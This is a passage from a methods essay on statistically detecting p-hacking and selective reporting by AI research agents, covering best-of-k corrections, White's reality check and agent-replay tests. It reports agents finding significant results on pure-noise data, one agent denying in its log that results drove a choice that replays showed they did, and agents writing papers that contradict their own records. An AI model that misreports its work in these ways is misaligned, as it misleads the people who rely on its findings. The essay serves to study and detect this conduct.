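The threshold also differs from the 0.05 that p-curve assumes. An agent trying to improve a model usually wants to beat the baseline or the best earlier score, and it may stop as soon as it does. If the method has no effect and the baseline is known precisely, a score just above the baseline has a one-sided p-value of about 0.5. An agent that stops at its first score above the baseline therefore produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. P-curve keeps only the one in ten below 0.05 and discards the rest, including those closest to the agent's threshold.

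Results in the same paper are rarely independent. If an agent compares ten variants with one baseline, and the baseline scores low by chance, all ten variants look better. If each variant and the baseline have the same number of runs, any two of the measured gains have a correlation of 0.5. Ten such results then give only about as much information about the average gain as 1.8 independent ones.

A fourth obstacle is that many new ideas make a model worse. Elliott and colleagues' proof that the p-curve never rises without p-hacking doesn't cover one-sided tests when some true effects are negative, as they point out in the 2021 paper. Suppose honest agents each test one method that is truly one standard error worse than the baseline. Only 0.4% of the tests are significant. Of the significant p-values, 27% lie between 0.04 and 0.05 and 11% lie below 0.01, so the curve rises without any p-hacking.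 The upper limits still hold, so they are a safer basis for a test.

### A version for margins over a baseline

A reader could still apply the idea to machine learning by working with margins over the baseline. The following procedure is a proposal, and its figures are calculations, not results from a real set of papers:

1. Take one comparison from each paper by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first one in the abstract.
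2. Measure the variation between seeds and use it to turn each margin into a test statistic.
3. Pool many papers by the same agent, with the same model and scaffold.
4. Compare the number of results just above the baseline with the number just below it.
5. Repeat the analysis on tasks where no real gain is possible.

For the second step, let $d$ be the margin, $s$ the standard deviation between seeds, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the number of runs behind the new method's score and the baseline's. The test statistic is

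$$z = \frac{d}{s\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}}.$$

The email agent reported a margin of 1.4 points from one run. With an $s$ of 0.6 and five baseline runs, $z$ is 2.13 and the one-sided p-value is 0.017. If an agent ran a useless method 40 times and reported only the best run, $z$ would average 1.97, which is almost as high.

The p-value also depends on how well the reader knows $s$. If the 0.6 comes only from the five baseline runs, the appropriate t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.017. Small errors of this kind could easily create or hide a cluster of p-values near a threshold, so the baseline needs many more than five seeds.

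The fourth step catches searches that stop once they beat the baseline, but misses those that continue far past it. If the method is useless and the baseline's mean is precisely known, an honest agent that trains once gets a result within half a standard deviation above the baseline 19% of the time, and within half a standard deviation below it equally often. An agent that retrains until it beats the baseline gets a result in the upper band 38% of the time and never below the baseline. But the best of 40 runs would land in that band less than once in a million projects. The email agent searched far past the baseline, so its results would not pile up there.

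A real gain can also put more scores just above the baseline than just below it. If a method is one standard deviation better than the baseline, and honest agents each train it once, 62% of the scores within half a standard deviation of the baseline lie above it. Similarly, Elliott and colleagues leave out a popular test for extra results just above a significance threshold because the mix of true effects can produce a hump there by itself.

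Rounding could cause the same false alarm as in the economics papers. On a 500-question test, accuracy moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so some scores will tie with the baseline. A reader should use unrounded scores where they exist and decide how to count ties before looking at the results.

Tasks with no possible gain are the most informative part of the proposal, because any significant gain on them must come from luck, selection or a bug. For example, the agent could be given random labels or a setting to tune that the training code ignores. Thomas and colleagues used labelling tasks with no true effect to test their protocol. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, and Claude wrote a plausible explanation for each spurious finding. A reader therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation to identify a false result.

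A reader needs far fewer of these tasks than published papers, because an honest agent gets a significant result on only 5% of the tasks, while an agent that tries 20 independent configurations gets at least one on 64%. The 64% doesn't depend on which significant result the agent reports. If the reader gives an agent ten tasks and treats three or more significant results as a warning, the honest agent triggers the warning about 1% of the time and the searching agent about 99% of the time.

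If the agent always reports its smallest p-value, the same tasks can also give a rough run count. Setting the formula for the smallest p-value to one half gives

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - \text{median } p)}.$$

A median of 0.034 would imply about 20 independent tries. Forty similar runs might count as only 20 independent ones, but 20 is still the right number for judging how much the search could have improved the result by chance.

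*phack*, a software package for searching through statistical analyses, automates part of this. It reports the best result, lists everything it tried, and gives a p-value for the whole search, calibrated on what the same search would find if there were no effect. This is possible because *phack* runs the search itself. A reader who has only the finished papers would need access to the agent to do the same, and an agent that notices its labels are random may search less than on a real project.

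## Selection models when the number of runs is known

P-curve uses only the shape of the distribution of significant p-values. A selection model also includes a rule for how likely each result was to be reported, which lets a reader estimate the size of the true effect. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* treats p-curve as a version of a selection method that Hedges proposed in 1984, and finds in simulations that p-curve works reasonably well but not as well as Hedges's method.

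Let $z$ be a measured gain over the baseline in standard errors and $\theta$ the true gain in the same units. If $f(z \mid \theta)$ is the ordinary density of the result and $w(z)$ is the probability that somebody reports it, the density of reported results is

$$f_{\text{rep}}(z \mid \theta) = \frac{w(z)\, f(z \mid \theta)}{\int w(u)\, f(u \mid \theta)\, du}.$$

The denominator rescales the density so that it adds up to one. Suppose 1,000 users each have an agent test a useless method once. They publish every result that is significant at the 5% level and one in ten of the others. About 50 significant results and 95 others appear, so 34% of the published results are significant, compared with about 5% if every result were published.

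### Estimating the chance of being reported

A reader of published papers doesn't know $w$ and has to estimate it. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) treats $w$ as a step function of the p-value, so all results between two adjacent cut-offs have the same chance of being reported. The height of each step is estimated together with the mean and variance of the true effects. In machine learning, one cut-off should probably be a one-sided p-value of 0.5, the point where a score starts to beat the baseline.

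*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proved that either of two kinds of data is enough to work out $w$ without assuming its shape. The first is a set of replications that researchers publish whatever the outcome. Without selection, an original result of 2.5 followed by a replication of 1.0 should be as common as the reverse. If the first order is ten times as common, a result of 2.5 is ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1.0.

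The second kind is a set of studies with different standard errors. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise ones with more noise added. If the imprecise studies have a gap where the insignificant results should be, the gap shows how many are missing relative to the significant ones. This works only if the size of the true effect is unrelated to the standard error. An agent that adds seeds until a small gain becomes significant would break that condition, because its small gains would have small standard errors.

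Both approaches estimate only the relative chances that significant and non-significant results are reported. Reporting all significant results and a tenth of the others produces the same mix of published results as reporting half of the significant results and a twentieth of the others. The correction doesn't need the absolute chances, but a reader can't use it to work out how many results went unreported.

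Andrews and Kasy estimated that, among 18 economics experiments that other researchers had replicated, an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to appear as a significant one. Their estimate was 3.8% when they used only the original results and their standard errors. Part of this selection came from the replicators, who had chosen the most important significant finding in each paper.

The corrected estimate for a single result is the true effect that would make that result the median of the distribution of reported results. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low. If significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, a $z$ of 2.2 falls to about 1.1, while a $z$ of 5 barely changes. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals in economics included zero, compared with two before.

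### A new method or the same one again

P-hacking needs a different model from publication bias. Moss and De Bin (2020), in *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking*, explain why with two invented characters. Alice, an editor, rejects most studies with large p-values and receives a new study of a different effect after each rejection. Bob, a researcher, chooses a significance level and keeps working on the same study until he reaches it.

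Alice's choices change which true effects readers learn about, because studies of large effects are more likely to pass her selection. Bob reaches significance whatever the true effect is, so his choices don't change this. A model built for Alice's data assumes that many studies of small or negative effects are missing, and lowers its estimate of the average effect to account for them. If the data came from Bob, those studies never existed, so the estimate is too low.

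Moss and De Bin simulated sets of 100 studies whose true effects varied widely around an average of 0.2. When the studies were p-hacked, the p-hacking model estimated the average at 0.23 and the publication-bias model estimated −0.27. The p-hacking model did about as badly when the studies had publication bias instead. With a true average of zero, it estimated 0.36, while the publication-bias model estimated −0.01. The two models gave nearly the same estimates when the true effects varied little.

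An agent that retrains one method with new seeds until a run beats the baseline behaves like Bob. An agent that drops a method after a bad score and invents another is closer to Alice. Many agents do both. A reader who has only the published scores must guess how much of each an agent did, but a reader who also has the log can see what changed between runs.

### From inferred runs to recorded ones

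Andrews and Kasy also write down the likelihood for readers who know more than the published results. Suppose an agent keeps retraining one method, stops at the first $z$ above 1.645 (a one-sided p-value of 0.05) and reports 2.2. A reader who knows only the stopping rule would use

$$\frac{\varphi(2.2-\theta)}{1-\Phi(1.645-\theta)},$$

which is largest at a true gain of about 0.8 standard errors. If a job scheduler's records show that 19 earlier runs fell short, the likelihood becomes

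$$\Phi(1.645-\theta)^{19}\,\varphi(2.2-\theta),$$

and the most likely gain drops almost to zero. If the log also has the 19 scores, the reader can average all 20 and hardly needs a selection model.

### The best of k equal runs

Now suppose the agent completes all $k$ runs and reports the highest score. A run with result $z$ is reported only if the other $k-1$ runs score lower. If all the runs are independent and have the same true gain, this has probability $\Phi(z-\theta)^{k-1}$. On average a run has one chance in $k$ of being the best, so rescaling multiplies the density by $k$:

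$$f_{\text{rep}}(z \mid \theta) = k\,\varphi(z-\theta)\,\Phi(z-\theta)^{k-1}.$$

Here a run's chance of being reported depends on the true gain as well as the run's own result, because the competing runs share that gain. Andrews and Kasy's basic model doesn't allow this dependence, but their extension of it does when replications are available.

Suppose the email agent trains one configuration with 20 seeds and reports the best score, 83.32%. The baseline's mean is 82.0%, known precisely, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, so $z = 2.2$. For a single run, the one-sided p-value would be 0.014. For the best of 20 it is

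$$1-\Phi(2.2)^{20} \approx 0.24.$$

The median-unbiased gain solves $\Phi(2.2-\hat\theta)^{20} = 0.5$, which gives $\hat\theta \approx 0.4$. The reported gain of 1.3 points shrinks to about 0.2. The same calculation for other run counts gives:

| Runs tried ($k$) | Corrected p-value | Corrected gain (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
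| 40 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.75 | −0.3 |

Subtracting the expected inflation for 20 seeds, 1.87 standard errors, would give nearly the same estimate. Using the density also gives a confidence interval of −0.8 to 1.2 standard errors, or 81.5% to 82.7% accuracy. This interval is about half as wide as the one for a single run, because the best of 20 equal runs varies less than one run. The extra precision depends on the assumption that the runs are equal.

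When an agent reports the largest result from 20 runs, the correction is 1.8 standard errors for any $z$. A $z$ of 5 would therefore fall to 3.2, whereas it would hardly change under the ten-to-one publication rule. Applying a model of journal publication to such an agent would correct strong results too little.

### Bounding the run count without a log

The formula needs $k$, which papers often omit. The same problem occurs in finance, where analysts search for investment strategies by testing them on past prices (backtesting). Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, point out that investors can't judge how overfitted a strategy is when analysts don't say how many configurations they tried. The paper *Backtesting* discounts the reported performance of such strategies, but it leaves the number of tests to the user's judgement and recommends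 checking how much the discount changes with that number.

The computing budget can narrow the guess. The following bounds are calculations and have not been tried on real agents. If a run costs at least $c$ GPU-hours and the project used at most $C$, then $k$ is at most $C/c$. The reader can compare that limit with the largest run count at which the result stays significant:

$$k_{\max} = \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln \Phi(z)}.$$

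If an agent reports only the best of several independent runs, a $z$ of 2.2 is still significant at the one-sided 5% level when there were at most three runs. The limit is 37 runs for a $z$ of 3 and about 1,600 for a $z$ of 4. If the agent had one GPU for a weekend and each run takes 15 minutes, it completed at most 192 runs. A $z$ of 4 would be significant even if it reported the best of all 192, but a $z$ of 3 would not.

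The compute $c$ has to be the least needed to get another score, which may be far less than a full run takes. If scoring a saved checkpoint takes one second, ten GPU-hours are enough for 36,000 scores, and even a $z$ of 4 could be luck if those scores were independent. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so a limit of 36,000 greatly overstates the possible selection, but a limit of 40 full runs would understate it.

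A lower bound on $k$ can also be enough. If the paper's tables list ten runs of equal standing, $k$ is at least ten, and the selection-adjusted p-value for a $z$ of 2.2 is at least 0.13.

### Correlated runs

Scores on the same test set share some luck. Suppose 20 configurations are equally accurate, their scores have a correlation of 0.7, and the best has a $z$ of 2.2. The chance that the highest of 20 worthless configurations would do at least as well is

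$$1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(a)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.2-\sqrt{0.7}\,a}{\sqrt{0.3}}\right)^{20} da \approx 0.09,$$

where $a$ is the luck that all 20 share. The corrected gain is about 1.2 standard errors, compared with 0.4 for independent runs. Ignoring the correlation can therefore hide a real improvement.

A common shortcut is to replace $k$ with an effective number of independent runs, but that number depends on which quantity it is meant to reproduce. In this example, about seven independent runs would give the same p-value, while four would give the same expected inflation. At a $z$ of 3, it would take about ten to match the p-value. The average of the 20 scores measures the configurations' shared gain as precisely as 1.4 independent scores would. An effective run count therefore means little without an explanation of how it was calculated.

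### Configurations of different quality

The best-of-$k$ density also assumes that every run has the same true gain. This is reasonable for seeds of one configuration but not for 20 different configurations, where the top run may have won partly because its configuration is better.

The discarded scores show how much the configurations differ. Suppose the 20 scores average zero, each has a standard error of 1, and their luck is independent. If their variance is about 1, noise explains all of it, and the best estimate of the winner's true gain is zero. If their variance is 2, noise explains half and real differences the other half. Assuming that the true gains follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the expected true gain of a configuration that scored $z$ is

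$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}(z-\mu).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the winner's $z$ of 2.2 shrinks to 1.1. The result needs no further correction for picking the winner, because the formula already shrinks high scores towards the average.

Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the configurations are all equal, the estimate will fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the true variance in 95% of projects. Running several seeds per configuration helps, because the spread within each configuration measures seed noise directly. The email agent ran five seeds for each of its eight configurations, so a reader can estimate the seed noise from its log.

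### White's reality check

If the log also has each model's answers, a reader can measure the correlations from the data instead of assuming a value. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best model from a search beats a benchmark. He developed the method for forecasts over time, but writes that it applies directly to a model chosen on a held-out test set. For the email agent's 40 models and 1,000 test emails, it would work like this:

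1. Give each model +1 for every email that it gets right and the baseline gets wrong, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average these values for each model and take the highest average.
3. Draw 1,000 emails at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model. Compute each model's new average, subtract its original average, and keep the highest result.
4. Repeat the draw 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws whose highest result exceeds the one in step 2.

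Subtracting the original average simulates the case where no model is better or worse than the baseline. Using the same emails for every model preserves the correlations between the models' results.

White tried the method on 3,654 models that forecast daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Each used three of 29 indicators. Tested alone, the best model had a p-value of 0.107, and allowing for the search raised it to 0.367. Under the formula for independent tries, searching about four models would have raised it as much. The increase was no larger because the 3,654 models overlapped heavily.

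The reality check also suits agents that work in parallel, because it can update its result one model at a time. It stores only the best result so far and one number for each random draw, so several agents can add to the same search if they share the draws.

nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011) explains that adding poor, irrelevant models can make the check less likely to detect a real improvement, and that Hansen modified the test in 2005 to address this. Suppose one of the email agent's runs had diverged and sorted only 12.5% of emails correctly. The check subtracts the run's average, so every simulated draw would treat it as being as good as the baseline. Its differences from the baseline would also vary about 1.6 times as much as those of an ordinary configuration, so it would often have the highest simulated result even though it had no chance of winning. Logging failed runs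 honestly would therefore make it harder for an agent to show a real improvement.

The check also accounts only for chance in the choice of test emails, not for variation between random seeds, so a small p-value supports a claim about the trained model but not about the method.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

An investment's Sharpe ratio is its average return above a safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) corrects this ratio for the number of strategies an analyst tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Accuracy on 1,000 emails follows a bell curve closely enough that only the first correction matters here.

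The method raises the hurdle from zero to the score that the best of $N$ worthless trials would be expected to reach. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the scores across trials, the hurdle is approximately

$$v\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

with $\gamma \approx 0.577$ and $e \approx 2.718$. For 20 independent trials with $v = 1$, this is 1.9. A $z$ of 2.2 clears it by only 0.3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.38.

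The exact p-value was 0.24, so the method is stricter than necessary for equal, independent runs. It assumes that the best of 20 scores varies as much as a single score. At 95% confidence, it requires a $z$ of about 3.5, which the best of 20 worthless runs reaches only 0.4% of the time.

The method handles correlation well if all trials are equally correlated, because shared luck doesn't spread the scores apart. With a correlation of 0.7, $v$ falls to 0.55 and the hurdle to 1.04, almost exactly the expected inflation. Analysts often group similar trials and use the number of groups as $N$, which makes sense if they measure $v$ between groups. But using four groups with the spread of the individual scores would correct for the same correlation twice, lowering the hurdle to about 0.6.

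Real differences between configurations have the opposite effect. If they double the variance, as in the example above, the hurdle rises to 2.7 and the winner falls below it, even though its expected true gain is 1.1.

An agent can also lower the hurdle by adding pointless runs. Suppose it runs 20 real trials and then 80 copies of the baseline, which all score zero. The number of runs rises to 100, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45, so the hurdle drops from 1.9 to 1.1. This could happen by accident if an agent tunes a setting that does nothing and keeps the seed fixed. Copies of the baseline barely affect the reality check, because their difference from the baseline is always zero.

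### Runs that depend on earlier runs

If no configuration beats the baseline and every run has a new seed, each run's seed luck is independent of everything the agent has learned. The corrected p-value for the best of 20 runs is therefore valid even if the agent chose every configuration after seeing the previous score.

The agent's decision to stop can still spoil it. Suppose the agent computes the corrected p-value after every run and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of a false success within 20 runs is

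$$1 - 0.95^{\,1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/20} \approx 0.17.$$

Setting $k$ to the largest number of runs the budget allowed, rather than the number the agent completed, brings the error rate back to 5% or less.

Test-set luck is harder to correct, because every run uses the same emails. The reality check redraws the emails but keeps the same 40 models. But on a different sample, the email agent's first 20 runs might have beaten the baseline, and it would never have tried delaying the extra weight. White assumes the user has already specified how to generate the models. He also suggests that a longer search needn't hide a real improvement if the models' complexity is controlled, but an agent that writes its own code has no obvious limit on complexity.

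The deflated Sharpe ratio and an effective run count both account only for the trials in the log. Gunsilius and colleagues address this limitation by replaying the agent on resampled data to estimate its selection rule, then using that estimate to correct the p-value.

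## Replaying the agent to measure its selection

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate an agent's selection rule by running the agent again, so they don't need a run count or a theory of how the agent searches.

### The procedure

Suppose an agent analyses a trial of a job-training programme with 2,000 participants and reports that the programme raised women's earnings (p = 0.03). A researcher would check the result like this:

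1. Save the agent's chosen analysis as a program that runs on any dataset with the same columns.
2. Draw many random subsamples of, say, 200 participants, with nobody appearing twice in the same subsample.
3. Run the saved program on each subsample. Those with a p-value of 0.03 or less go in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable one.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt, and let it do the whole project again.
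5. Count how often it chooses women's earnings in each group.

If the results did not influence the agent's choice, it should choose women's earnings about equally often in both groups. Choosing it more often in the favourable group is evidence of selection.

The fourth step takes almost all the time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. The method therefore first sorts the subsamples into groups and uses a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs, which cut the total time by a factor of three to five.

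The agent may describe the same analysis in different words from one replay to the next. In each replay, it therefore writes down its statistical model and null hypothesis before it sees the original ones, then judges whether they match, ignoring differences in code and wording.

The resampled data also have to look like ordinary data. Sampling with replacement would repeat some participants, which an agent might notice. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them, so Gunsilius and colleagues now update the documentation for every subsample.

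### Why the ratio multiplies the p-value

Let $u$ be the reported p-value and $S$ the event that the agent selects this analysis. A reader needs to know how often a useless programme would give a p-value this small among the datasets on which the agent selects the analysis. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(p \le u \mid S) = \Pr(p \le u) \times \frac{\Pr(S \mid p \le u)}{\Pr(S)} = u\,\lambda.$$

The last step holds because an exactly valid p-value falls at or below $u$ with probability $u$ when there is no real effect. The ratio $\lambda$ is the rate at which the agent selects the analysis on favourable data, divided by the rate at which it selects the analysis overall.

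Suppose the agent chooses women's earnings on 60% of favourable datasets and 25% of all datasets. Then $\lambda$ is 60/25, or 2.4, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.072. If both rates were 25%, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

The 25% is not a simple average over the replays, because the researcher decides how many replays each group gets. If the programme did nothing, only a share $u$ of datasets would be favourable. With selection rates of $a_1$ in the favourable group and $a_0$ in the other, the corrected p-value is

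$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

In the example, $a_0$ is about 24%. If it were zero, meaning the agent chose the analysis only when it looked good, the corrected p-value would be 1.

This builds on Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, who showed how to correct a p-value when the selection rule is known. If somebody reports a p-value of $x$ with probability $s(x)$, the correction is

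$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\int_0^p s(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 s(x)\,dx}.$$

If a researcher reports only p-values of 0.05 or less, the formula turns a p-value of 0.03 into 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. An agent's $s(x)$ is unknown, but the formula needs only its averages below and above the reported p-value, and replays estimate both.

### Results on data with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured twice. The programme had no effect on any of them. The prompt told agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore as they saw fit. All four agents often reported a significant result:

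| Agent | Share of null datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

This experiment tested the correction only on GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays per dataset, the agent's false positives fell from 97 of 99 datasets to 5 of 99 (one dataset dropped out because of a coding error). That matches the intended 5%, although with so few datasets the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Another test used data from three published economics studies, with a random placebo in place of the treatment. There, the same agent's false positives fell from 97% to 5.9% of 102 datasets.

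The method is better at rejecting these findings than at measuring how strongly the agent selected. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The second rate amounts to about one match in the 400 unfavourable replays for each dataset, and the corrected p-value depends heavily on that match. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay chose the original analysis. The method then gives no estimate and treats the result as not significant, which helps keep false positives low.

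A simulation with a known selection rule tests the arithmetic more directly. The rule is to report the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, which gives false positives in about 22% of datasets. With 100 replays in each group, the correction lowered the rate to 4.2% and led to the same conclusion as the exact correction in 98% of datasets.

The correction also misses some real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues set the simulated programme to raise employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test of employment planned from the start would have detected this effect 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the replay test. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The agents' saved programs, run once on new data of the same size, found a significant result 68% of the time for the smaller effect and 98% for the larger one. Where new data are easy to get,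 a single confirmation is therefore better than the 240 replays each of these tests used.

### Two applications

In one application, GPT-6-Luna received a survey of 154,921 people in 46 countries. A group that favours immigration asked it whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state and requested the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed (p = 0.0123) because it had "the clearest negative estimate", although the group would have liked the opposite result.

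On subsamples of 16 countries, the agent chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 others. That gives a $\lambda$ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, which is still significant after allowing for the limited number of replays. In its log, the agent called the other regressions a "breadth check" and denied that results drove its decision. The replays suggest that they did, so an agent's account of its own choice can't replace the test.

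The other application used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. GPT-6-Luna was asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, and it reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose that analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of the others, so $\lambda$ was 1.72 and the p-value rose to 0.043. The 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value was 0.052, so the finding no longer counts as significant.

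Reading the analyses for errors would not have revealed the selection. A stronger model judged 98.5% of the replayed analyses methodologically sound. Yet the agents chose each common way of measuring employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't.

### When the agent did not select

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on the restaurant data. It chose its original analysis in 90.2% of favourable replays and 90.4% of the others, which gives a $\lambda$ of 1.00 and leaves its p-value at 0.041. In 97% of replays it openly declined to lead with the most compelling result. On the full data it looked at about 30 results and explained that choosing the smallest p-value from them "would overstate the evidence".

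One possible explanation is that the model recognised the data, since it mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of sessions. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore disguised the names, dates and scales and ran the model again. It chose the same analysis less often, but still about equally often in both groups (77.7% and 77.2%). The result doesn't show that the model is immune to selection, because the same model reported significant findings on 74% of the null datasets.

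They also checked that the method makes no adjustment when the choice is fixed. They told GPT-6-Luna to report one named regression on the immigration data whatever the result, and it did so in all 200 replays, which gave a $\lambda$ of 1. They then told it to report that regression only if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. $\lambda$ was then 14.3, and the p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact value of 0.35.

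### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Many agents corrected their results for multiple testing without being asked, usually by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) or by using a refinement of this called Holm's method. Such corrections work if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might have reported on any dataset. The agents instead counted the tests they ran, and that number depended on the data.

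On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. It reported 129 distinct analyses across its replays, so 26 was too few for a valid correction. But correcting for 38 or more would raise the p-value to 1. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053, because it adjusts only for how much the choice of this analysis depended on the results.

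The agents also gave their corrections little prominence. On the null datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But none of the agents gave the corrected p-value as its main result, and at most a quarter of the reports mentioned it in the opening.

Correcting for every test also reduces statistical power. On 49 datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time and judged 30 of the findings significant. With a correction based on how often it chooses that analysis when there is no effect, which replay estimates, 39 would have been significant.

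### What the method assumes

Replaying the agent measures all of the selection only if the user wrote the prompt before seeing the data and left it unchanged. If the user reads a dull result and tells the agent to look again, the user has done part of the selection, and replaying the agent with the original prompt will miss that part.

The saved program must give a valid p-value for the chosen analysis. The method doesn't detect when an agent settles on one regression, computes the standard errors in several ways and reports the smallest p-value, because it treats replays that differ only in their standard errors as the same choice.

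The agents must also describe their analyses accurately and recognise a match. In the restaurant study, a stronger model checked the matches in place of GPT-6-Luna. The descriptions themselves remained unchecked, although several of the research agents discussed earlier wrote papers that contradicted their own records.

The hardest condition to check is stability, which requires the agent's selection to depend on results about as much in a small sample as in the full one. Suppose a real effect on working hours is obvious among 2,000 participants but undetectable among 200. The agent may then select working hours over women's earnings in the full data but not in the subsamples, so $\lambda$ estimated from the subsamples would not describe its selection in the full data. More replays would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

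Subsamples also retain some of the chance patterns that led the agent to select the analysis. The resulting distortion is guaranteed to disappear as the subsample becomes a smaller share of the data, but it can be large in practice. If an agent selects an analysis a quarter of the time, the published bound allows the estimated selection rate to be off by up to 26 percentage points with a tenth of the data, and by up to 49 points with 16 of 46 countries. These are worst cases over all possible agents, and the errors in the simulations were much smaller. However, the simulations used a tenth of the data or less, while both applications used more than a third.

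Finally, the agent has to choose the original analysis in enough replays to give a usable count. A request to "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis in every replay.

### The agentic bootstrap

Instead of changing the data and watching the agent's choice, a researcher can keep the data fixed and collect many analyses of them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, call this the agentic bootstrap. They use it to estimate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have done. If $T$ is the result of a randomly drawn analysis and $t_0$ the reported one, then

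$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}.$$

To produce the analyses, they gave agents personas with opposing or neutral views on the question and had each agent fit 100 models. A separate reviewer discarded models with major errors. For the question of immigration and welfare, the agents fit over 6,000 models, and 4,392 passed review. This cost about $100. At the same $1.68 per agent run, 640 replays would cost about $1,100.

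They compared these models with 897 analyses of the same question by human research teams. If the teams' results had been typical draws, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may have another cause, since people may analyse data differently from agents, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods no agent had tried.

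An m-value can also miss selection. Gunsilius and colleagues computed one for GPT-6-Luna's immigration result, using 811 analyses from 60 sessions. About 12% were at least as negative, so the m-value was 0.23 and the result looked ordinary. Yet the replays had shown that the agent was more than twice as likely to choose this result when it looked significant. An m-value can also suggest selection where there was none, because a researcher who fixed the analysis in advance may still get an unusual result.

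The m-value depends on which personas the researcher includes, so adding one with extreme views could make an extreme result look typical. Miao and colleagues found that their m-values changed little when they rebuilt the comparison with a different company's agent. But when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, its central effect had disappeared in newer models. 22 of 37 agents reported a significant result that agreed with their persona when run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but none did on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Personas may therefore no longer produce the range of analyses that the m-value requires.

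### Replaying choices among stored training runs

These experiments all used surveys and trials, where an analysis takes seconds to run. The following extensions to machine learning are reasoning, not results.

Replaying a whole training project would take a lot of compute. The email agent did 40 runs, so 240 replays would require about 9,600 runs. At 15 minutes per run, that is 2,400 GPU-hours for a project that originally took ten. Training on a tenth of the emails would use less compute but could violate the stability condition, because the best method for 2,000 emails may not be the best for 20,000.

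Replaying only the choice of what to report takes less compute. If the log has every model's answer to each of the 1,000 test emails, a researcher can draw 100 emails at random and recompute all 40 scores without training anything. A fresh agent then receives those scores, along with all the other information the original agent had when it chose, and picks a run to report. The researcher repeats this with new draws, sorts the draws by whether the originally reported run convincingly beats the baseline, and compares how often the agent picks that run in each group.

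Resampling stored answers is already common. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), for example, compared search agents using 100,000 resamples of their recorded answers, without running the agents again. The method here also asks an agent to choose again for each resample.

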